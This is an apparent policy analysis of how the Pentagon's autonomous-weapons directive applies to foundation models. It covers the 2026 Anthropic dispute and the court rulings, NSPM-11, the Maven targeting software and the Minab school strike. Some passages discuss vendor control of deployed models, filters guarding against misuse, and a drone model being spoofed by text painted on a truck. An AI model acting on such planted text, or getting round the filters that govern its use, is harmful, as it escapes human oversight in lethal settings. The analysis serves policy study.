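Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In that position, Michael is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company believed that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address. Better models could remove the first objection, but the second would remain until the law changed. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and did not question the Pentagon's operational expertise. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply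 held values, so its position was not purely technical.

Michael's objection was about control. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports connected this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

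Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

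Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, stressed how much military work Claude already did, including intelligence analysis and simulation. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree to them.

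### The measures of February and March

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using it six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to dictate how the military fights. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He wrote that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

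The formal letter, dated 3 March, was narrower than the announcement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so most customers were unaffected. The Pentagon's chief information officer soon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days.

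Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "we are very close here".

Despite its rhetoric, the Pentagon had a reasonable concern. A military that relies on a model in its plans has to know which uses the supplier will allow in a crisis, and the directive does not define "lethal autonomous warfare." The two sides could have disagreed about whether the term covered, for instance, an automatic gun that defends a ship against piloted aircraft. A clearer definition or a different supplier would also have dealt with that problem, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

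### OpenAI's contract and the directive

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. It published the main terms the next day and added to them on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract itself allows "all lawful purposes" and then sets conditions, two of which concern weapons:

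- The Pentagon may not use the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.
- "Per DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)", AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must go through rigorous verification, validation and testing before deployment.

The first condition is much weaker than OpenAI's red line, because the directive permits autonomous weapons and requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", not human control. The condition may still have some effect. For example, if the Pentagon has classified a weapon as semi-autonomous, its policy requires a person to select the targets, so OpenAI's model could not make that choice. But it is hard to see which policy would require human control of an autonomous weapon that has passed both senior reviews.

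The second condition turns part of an internal Pentagon policy into a contract term, which an "any lawful use" clause alone would not do for OpenAI. OpenAI argues that its contract refers to the policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the terms. The date in the testing condition supports this argument. But the condition on human control has no date and refers only to "Department policy", so the Pentagon could plausibly claim that it means the policy in force at the time.

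OpenAI relies at least as much on how it delivers the model. It runs the model only in the cloud, keeps control of the filters and other safeguards around it, and has employees with security clearances working on the project. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons would require its models to run on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone.

The directive's definitions, however, do not depend on where the computer is. A drone could send pictures to a data center, where a model picks a vehicle and sends back an order to attack. If no person selects the vehicle, the drone and the model together work as an autonomous weapon. Jamming and delays make this design impractical against a capable enemy, but not against every enemy. OpenAI's safeguards would have to detect and block such use. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked to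 the press.

Anthropic's contract flatly banned two uses, but the company could not monitor or alter Claude Gov once the Pentagon had it. OpenAI accepted a conditional ban and kept technical control. It also said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company at a preliminary stage on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, disagreed about the urgency and declined on 8 April to suspend the designation challenged there. The judges weighed limited financial harm to one company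 against having a court manage military AI purchases during an active conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10, US Code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk at issue | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
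| Result | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in November | Designation set aside | Designation in force, rehearing request pending |

Lin, writing for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that the company should have had a chance to respond first. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government had backed away from its claim of a "backdoor" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose a different vendor, but she found that the broad penalties it imposed on top of that choice were illegal.

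The D.C. Circuit majority held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small site that follows AI lawsuits, quotes the opinion at length. The majority did not treat the lack of a remote off switch as decisive, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot go on using an old version forever. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

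Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Lin's conclusion fits the ordinary idea of a saboteur better, but the 2018 law is worded more broadly than the one Lin applied, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

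On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed decisions favorable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

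If the panel's ruling stands, a supplier takes a serious risk by insisting on stricter limits for autonomous weapons than the Pentagon's own. The directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite, would then matter more as a limit on how the military uses a foundation model in a weapon.

### NSPM-11's terms for vendors

While the cases were pending, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI on 5 June. It also orders an update of the directive. For companies, the main provisions of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) are these:

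- Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too.
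- Agencies may grant exceptions of up to one year for reasons such as operational need or testing, and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days.
- The Pentagon and intelligence agencies must revise their purchasing rules so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026), Horowitz and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, connected these terms to the fight with Anthropic. Shanahan thought the memorandum came too late to affect the lawsuits but could give the administration a "do-over" if it lost. The exceptions also had an obvious use, since the National Security Agency was working with Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, despite the Pentagon's designation.

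In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements and tells clients that the government will end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how it uses their products. That is probably the intention, but the memorandum does not expressly mention usage policies. It prohibits companies from having the *capability* to prevent use, and a clause that Anthropic could not technically enforce did not clearly give it that capability.

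The wording is arguably a bigger problem for OpenAI's arrangement. A company that runs a model in its own cloud and updates the filters around it can block a request. A promise never to do so without approval might satisfy the memorandum, which allows compliance through contractual clauses. But OpenAI presents its independent control as the main reason to trust that the Pentagon will respect the red lines, and such a promise would remove much of that control's value.

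### One model inside a drone

How the directive applies to a foundation model depends on what the Pentagon does with the model, not on any of these contracts. Suppose engineers build an image-and-text model into the targeting system of the Army's launcher-hunting drone, where it examines each vehicle on camera and selects which one to attack. The drone would still need both senior reviews. If a soldier picked the vehicle instead, the drone would not need those reviews, but the directive's rules on AI and testing would still apply.

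Some of those rules would be hard to satisfy with a foundation model. The Department of Defense directive requires technologies and data sources in a weapon to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A foundation model learns from an enormous collection of text and images, and its maker may keep the details secret. The Army would have to get access to those details through its contract, because the directive gives it no authority over the maker. Even with full access, engineers often cannot explain why the model gave a particular answer. In the Anthropic case, the government described these models in general as black boxes, which is hard to reconcile with the department's own requirement that weapons be explainable.

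The testing rules require an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which suits foundation models because they often show abilities and faults their makers did not plan. Testers must also identify any new "operating states" after a software change. They can manage this for the drone as a whole, which may be searching, tracking or attacking, but it is much less clear what the model's own operating states would be.

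Tests must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the drone's algorithms on new data. According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and must train a replacement. Engineers could change the model's instructions or add a filter much faster, and they could retrain part of the model if the supplier allowed it. The directive does not specify whether such partial fixes count as reprogramming.

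In his January memo, Hegseth asked for new models within 30 days of release, but switching to a substantially different algorithm may put the drone outside its earlier approval and require two new senior reviews. The Army could keep the old model in the drone for years, which the memo was meant to end. It could also treat each replacement as a minor change, but that would be hard to justify without extensive tests.

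### The same model as planner and analyst

In a second use, officers ask the model to draft a plan for a strike on an enemy airfield, much as the US military reportedly used Claude in the 2026 war with Iran. The model proposes targets, weapons, and the order and timing of the attacks. Officers edit and approve the plan, and pilots then drop guided bombs.

The directive covers the bombs, which are semi-autonomous weapons. It probably doesn't cover the planning software, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. It has no rule that would require anyone to test how often the model recommends the wrong building. The directive might apply to the software if the software sent its targets directly to armed drones, without a person choosing among them. The model would then perform the function that defines an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon would have good reason to review the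 software and the drones as one system.

In a third use, an analyst gives the model 300 pages of intelligence reports about the airfield and asks for a two-page summary. The directive clearly does not cover this use, because the model neither controls a weapon nor proposes a target. A mistake could still kill people. If the summary leaves out a report that refugees have moved into one of the hangars, the officers planning the strike may never learn of it. The Pentagon's general AI principles, its security rules and the law of war apply to this work, but the directive's testing requirements do not.

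Anthropic's limit on surveillance was even further from the directive's subject, because the mass collection of data about Americans involves no weapon. Only its limit on autonomous warfare overlapped with the directive, but the company wanted a prohibition, while the directive sets out a review process.

### Why the text does not name foundation models

Timing is part of the explanation. Horowitz's office worked on the revision in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year, eight weeks before the directive took effect. Military AI at the time mostly meant software for narrow tasks such as recognizing objects in pictures.

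Even if the directive had been written a year later, it might not have named foundation models, because it defines weapons by function rather than technology. Naming techniques would also have dated the text quickly. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a new policy in this field can be out of date within six months.

The directive also regulates the Pentagon and its weapons, not the companies that supply them. It has no rules on how a company trains a model, what usage policy it may attach, or whether it can change the model later. These questions rarely arose with older weapons, because weapons makers do not normally sell the same product to civilian customers or restrict how the military uses it.

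### "Explicit, well-defined uses"

Horowitz told NOTUS that his team drafted the directive to be adaptable to new technologies. The drone supports his claim, because the unamended text covers a foundation model in a weapon. The directive also leaves many details to guidance that officials can revise more easily. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, for example, issues guidance on testing AI in weapons and works with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to turn the AI principles into "concrete, testable requirements".

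One of those principles is a problem for his claim. To be "reliable", an AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the Pentagon must test it within those uses throughout its life. A foundation model is valuable because nobody has to define its uses beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI do not know every task their customers will find for a model, and testers cannot test the model on all of them.

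Horowitz could reply that the principle concerns the capability in the weapon, not everything the model can do. The drone's model has one explicit use, finding missile launchers in a certain kind of terrain, and the Army can test exactly that. This answer is good but incomplete, because the model keeps its other abilities when engineers install it in a drone. A model that can read might react to words painted on the roof of a truck, which a simple classifier would process only as shapes and colors. The directive requires AI in weapons to resist spoofing, so testers would have to look for tricks that have little to do with recognizing launchers.

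The answer works less well for a general assistant. If thousands of officers can type any request into the same model, its use changes with each request. The directive avoids this difficulty mostly by not covering such assistants. It adapts well to new technology inside a weapon, but hardly at all to software outside the weapon that influences the use of force.

The principle is also in tension with "any lawful use". The two do not strictly conflict, since a contract can permit every lawful use while the Pentagon defines and tests each deployment separately. But Anthropic's usage policy named applications for which Claude was not ready, and a vendor that accepts "any lawful use" gives up the power to prohibit them. The Pentagon then has to judge for itself whether the model is ready. It has a procedure for doing this for autonomous weapons, and Michael, who rejected Anthropic's limits, would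 be one of the officials applying it.

### Whether the AI principles are still in force

The Pentagon adopted its five AI principles in February 2020, during Trump's first term. The directive also requires weapons to follow the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a later plan to put the principles into practice. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have publicly withdrawn either document, but both have lost political support.

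The section on "responsible AI" in Hegseth's January memo, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", orders the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. It does not name the principles or the Pathway. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, took the order as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. NSPM-11 similarly instructs that all relevant policies be updated. It also rescinds President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security along with "associated guidance", but the principles predate that memorandum by more than four years, so the rescission probably does not cover them.

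Some evidence suggests that the documents are still in effect. A Department of the Air Force web page still listed the Pathway in March 2026, although old pages can stay online because nobody removes them. Somewhat better evidence came in October, when the Government Accountability Office found that AI projects do not always follow the department's guidelines, which implies that projects are supposed to follow them.

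The directive reproduces all five principles in full, so they would still apply to AI in weapons if Hegseth withdrew the 2020 memo, unless he also changed the directive. The Pathway is less protected because the directive only refers to it. For example, the directive requires weapons with AI to use "robust AI", and its glossary refers readers to the Pathway for the meaning of that term.

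## Target-recommendation software in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, used AI software to help find and rank targets. This kind of software, called a decision-support tool, analyzes data and recommends targets or courses of action but does not fire weapons. The directive covers most of the guided weapons that US forces used against Iran, but probably not the software that helped officers decide where to send them.

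### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, usually called Maven, which puts intelligence from many sources on a single map.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents to describe how an officer would use the system. Central Command's version took in data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The officer selects a box, and the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, comparing distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can then order the strike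 and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving information between them by hand.

Language models add a second layer that lets officers question the system in ordinary English, ask it for possible courses of action, or have it look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections. Anthropic's Claude had supplied this layer up to the war, by which time the company was already in its dispute with the Pentagon.

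About 20 people using Maven in Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. By September 2026, more than 100,000 Pentagon personnel were using the system (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### Official statements and press reports

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that his staff used "advanced AI tools" to sort through data. He said the tools could reduce hours or days of work to seconds, but DefenseScoop noted that he did not name them. He also said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In April he told a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

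General Michael Conley, who commands Air Force special operations, told HeliOps that his staff also used AI tools to convert top-secret intelligence into a form that drone crews could receive, so the crews could avoid Iranian threats. He said this put humans "on the loop". Conley was talking about moving information and Cooper about choosing targets, so their statements do not contradict each other.

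Most of the evidence about Maven comes from the press. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well the software had performed.

Public knowledge of Claude's role is even less certain. The Washington Post's account of Maven in Iran, which OODA Loop quotes, cites three unnamed people familiar with the system. According to The Decoder's summary of the coverage, the Post wrote that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Guardian added that Palantir's software recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If that is accurate, the software was doing part of a military lawyer's work,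 but a description of what the product can do is not enough to establish this.

### Checking the figure of 1,000 targets

Many accounts of the war mention 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Vision of Humanity attributes that number, and a total of more than 13,000 by 9 April, to Central Command. The White House gave a similar total for the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day, consistent with a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. These figures make an opening day of 1,000 plausible, since militaries usually prepare the first wave long in advance.

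The official figure counts the targets US forces struck, without showing how many of them AI had proposed, but later accounts often conflate the two. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Post's sources spoke of hundreds of suggestions. Ranking a target that analysts found years ago is also very different from finding a new one, and no published count separates the two.

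Some of these totals probably also count different things. In May, Cooper referred to 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept (2026). If US forces struck more than 13,000 separate targets with that many munitions, they averaged barely more than one per target, yet at least two missiles hit a single school.

Estimates of how much Maven sped up the campaign also conflict. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed, while Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the air force reached almost half the 2026 pace in 2003, without Maven, then Maven cannot account for a tenfold increase in strikes. The tenfold figure may instead refer to how much faster each analyst works.

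### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. Experts who examined images of the fragments found them consistent with a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that no other country in the war is known to operate, according to Just Security. Several news outlets reported that a preliminary US military inquiry concluded in March that the United States was responsible. Cooper later testified that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, but in July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released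 the findings. An official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that Central Command had received the findings in April.

Outdated data is the best-supported explanation. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One (2026), and satellite images showed playground markings as early as 2017. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several times after that, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

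Staff could also have caught the mistake later, because the software they used to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

Accounts of the part AI played differ:

- Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human analysts had failed to notice the changes in the pictures or to record the school.
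- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision.
- Bloomberg also cited officials involved in the unpublished review who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, together with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, retells that investigation under a headline that makes AI the sole culprit.

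These accounts are compatible. If people left a school listed in the database as a naval base, Maven could have ranked it highly because the base was important, and busy officers could have taken the ranking as a sign that someone had checked the target. But the inquiry has not been published, and the evidence that AI contributed is much weaker than the evidence that the data was wrong.

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, summarizing Bloomberg reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Maven still cannot correct the official database. More flags will also do little good if staff are allowed to ignore them, as they reportedly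 did before the Minab strike.

### One strike, step by step

Suppose Maven marks a building in Iran as a missile store and ranks it near the top of the day's list. It recommends a nearby fighter aircraft carrying a satellite-guided bomb. An officer looks at the picture and approves the strike. The pilot flies to the release point and drops the bomb, which steers itself to the coordinates.

| Step | Does the directive apply? |
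|---|---|
| Maven marks and ranks the building | Probably not, under paragraph 1.1.b.(7) |
| Maven recommends the aircraft and bomb | Probably not, for the same reason |
| An officer approves the strike | Yes, because the officer authorizes the use of a covered weapon |
| The satellite-guided bomb flies to the building | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon, but without senior review |
| Alternative: someone guides the bomb by hand with a laser | No, under paragraph 1.1.b.(4) |

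The more natural reading of paragraph 1.1.b.(7) is that it excludes Maven from the directive. That reading depends on the Pentagon's dictionary, which has long defined a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, materials, services, personnel and means of delivery that they need for self-sufficiency. The aircraft and its bomb can destroy the building using coordinates from a paper list, so they don't need Maven. A lawyer could still try to argue that Maven is "related equipment".

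If engineers put the same image-recognition model into an armed drone, the Department of Defense directive's rules on testing, auditable data and clear interfaces would apply to it, because it would be part of a weapon. The drone's operator would still see the same yellow box and make the same choice. The rules do not apply to the model in a command post, where it may influence many more strikes.

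The directive partly covers the officer who approves the software's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation without looking at it would arguably violate the duty of "appropriate care" in paragraph 1.2.b. However, the directive does not define appropriate care for cases where a recommendation is wrong, and it does not require the software's developers to make careful approval possible.

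Minab also shows how little the weapon rules can do about a bad target. The directive is meant to prevent weapon failures that lead to unintended engagements. The children were plainly not the intended victims, but on the reported facts, the missiles hit the building that the staff had entered as a target. The weapons therefore worked, and more testing of the Tomahawk would have made no difference.

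### How long each approval could take

A day has 86,400 seconds. If one person approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, each would get about 86 seconds. With more people, the average time per target is 1.44 minutes multiplied by the number of approvers on duty:

| Approvers on duty around the clock | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
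| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

If two members of the same group, such as an intelligence officer and a lawyer, had to check every target separately, only half as much time would be available for each check. The Pentagon has not published the number of approvers, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closest to reality.

The 86-second average therefore does not show that anyone approved a target that quickly. Staff could have spent weeks on some targets before the war, since the Minab compound was on a list that Central Command had long maintained. The average also combines targets that may need only a brief check, such as an isolated radar, with targets that may need a longer one, such as a building in a town.

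Some checks can't be done months ahead because they are meant to find recent changes. Under US procedures, staff should check a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Newser. If a proper check of new imagery and public sources takes one hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours. To finish within a day, Central Command would need 42 analysts working at all times, or 84 working 12-hour shifts. A large headquarters could do that if it had planned for it.

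There are signs that the military had too few people to check targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. Hegseth had also sharply cut a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to NPR's reporting on The Public's Radio. Software that lets 20 people produce as many targets as 2,000 saves labor in finding targets, but it doesn't reduce the number of buildings someone has to check. Defense One similarly concluded from Minab that Maven lets the process move faster than people can validate its steps.

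### Experiments on trust in machine advice

More time helps only if people use it to question the recommendation. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily "automation bias". A Patriot crew's shootdown of a British Tornado in 2003 is a well-known military example.

Horowitz and Kahn tested the tendency in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in International Studies Quarterly in 2024. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. A little training could therefore be worse than none, which is a concern for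 a system with 100,000 users. But the participants were members of the public, and trained officers may behave differently.

Two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, published in Scientific Reports in 2024, more closely resembled the decision in a strike cell. They briefly showed participants a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then repeated one without its mark. Participants decided whether it showed an enemy, received a robot's advice, and chose whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. The advice was random. When the advice contradicted their judgment, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

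That is a large effect, but the experiment's design made it likely. Participants saw each picture only briefly, so they had good reason to doubt their memory, and they could not ask for a second image. Officers using Maven can check other sources if they have time. The experiment is most relevant to the cases in the top rows of the table, where officers have almost no time to do so.

The reported events at Minab only partly fit this research. If CNN's sources are right, the staff ignored a warning from the software. Officers in a hurry may accept a machine's advice only when it doesn't slow them down. Automation bias alone does not explain that behavior, and training people to be more skeptical of AI would not necessarily help.

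Evidence from earlier operations does not settle whether Maven makes strikes more or less accurate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths from 25 to 79, an increase from about 0.4 deaths per strike to 0.5. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures don't support the claim that Maven reduced civilian harm, but they can't show that it caused the increase.

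### Whether to regulate the whole targeting chain

In their CSIS paper on defining autonomy, Bondar and Mande want the directive to treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. They argue that the decision to kill is increasingly made in the software that directs drones. A rule that covers each drone but leaves out the program assigning their targets would not cover the main decision. They point to Ukraine, where a program called Delta connects drones, sensors and other weapons in one network.

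Bondar and Mande's proposal is less clear about Maven. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. If so, Maven would not meet the proposal's definition, which requires software to be "capable of" selecting and engaging targets by itself. Yet Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would certainly include Maven, and perhaps also a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. The narrower definition suits a future system that gives orders to drones by itself, but only the broader description would have covered the software used in Iran.

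The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change".

The alternative is to leave these tools to the law of war, targeting doctrine and commanders. That law and doctrine apply whether a target comes from software, a spy or a map. The Joint Chiefs' manual on developing targets was already 230 pages long in 2016, according to *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016). The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) announced an updated targeting publication that follows revisions to the joint doctrine. Software also changes constantly,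 and three senior officials could not sensibly approve every update to a program with 100,000 users.

*Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends placing data and evaluation teams in the combatant commands. It also recommends spreading methods developed by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which operators and software engineers work together. The Pentagon took a step in the same direction with a memo of 9 March 2026 that made Maven a formal acquisition program, which is supposed to bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for its performance, according to Bloomberg (2026). The program's managers would set those standards, and they also want people to use the system.

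The existing rules already applied to the Minab strike, which makes it an awkward case for this approach. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the US military failed in its duty to take all feasible precautions and that the strike was not a blameless mistake. Yet doctrine lets commanders decide whether to use an important precaution, "target vetting", which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It remains unclear whether Central Command used it before the strike. There has also been little accountability since. Cooper said in May that he knew of only one active investigation into civilian casualties. There may also be no standard for judging the approving officer. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, Australia's published doctrine does not establish what the law should expect of a commander who has less than 90 seconds to consider a recommendation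 written by AI.

The most direct remedy for a case like Minab would be to change doctrine rather than redefine Maven as a weapon, which would not correct the database. The Pentagon could require vetting for any building in a populated area and require a named officer's approval before staff dismiss a warning about old data.

The directive's rules would help with a different danger, which is that the software itself is wrong or encourages people to approve its recommendations too quickly. The Pentagon could apply the requirements on realistic testing, clear interfaces and auditable data to target-recommendation software without adding the two senior reviews, as it already does for semi-autonomous weapons. Officials would still have to decide which programs the requirements cover. A list of functions, such as proposing or ranking targets for attack, would be easier to apply than a test of whether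 software can contribute to a death.

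## An AI agent in a cyber operation: the express exclusion

The Department of Defense directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". This exclusion is the first on its list and has no conditions.

Suppose Cyber Command, the headquarters for US military operations in computer networks, wants to shut down an enemy air-defense radar for two hours while American aircraft fly past. It gives the job to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out steps by itself. The agent enters the air-defense network, finds the computers the radar depends on, and disables the ones it chooses, with no person selecting them. If an attack drone with a warhead chose its own targets this way, it would need two senior reviews. The agent needs neither, and the directive's rules on testing, interfaces and human judgment do not apply to it.

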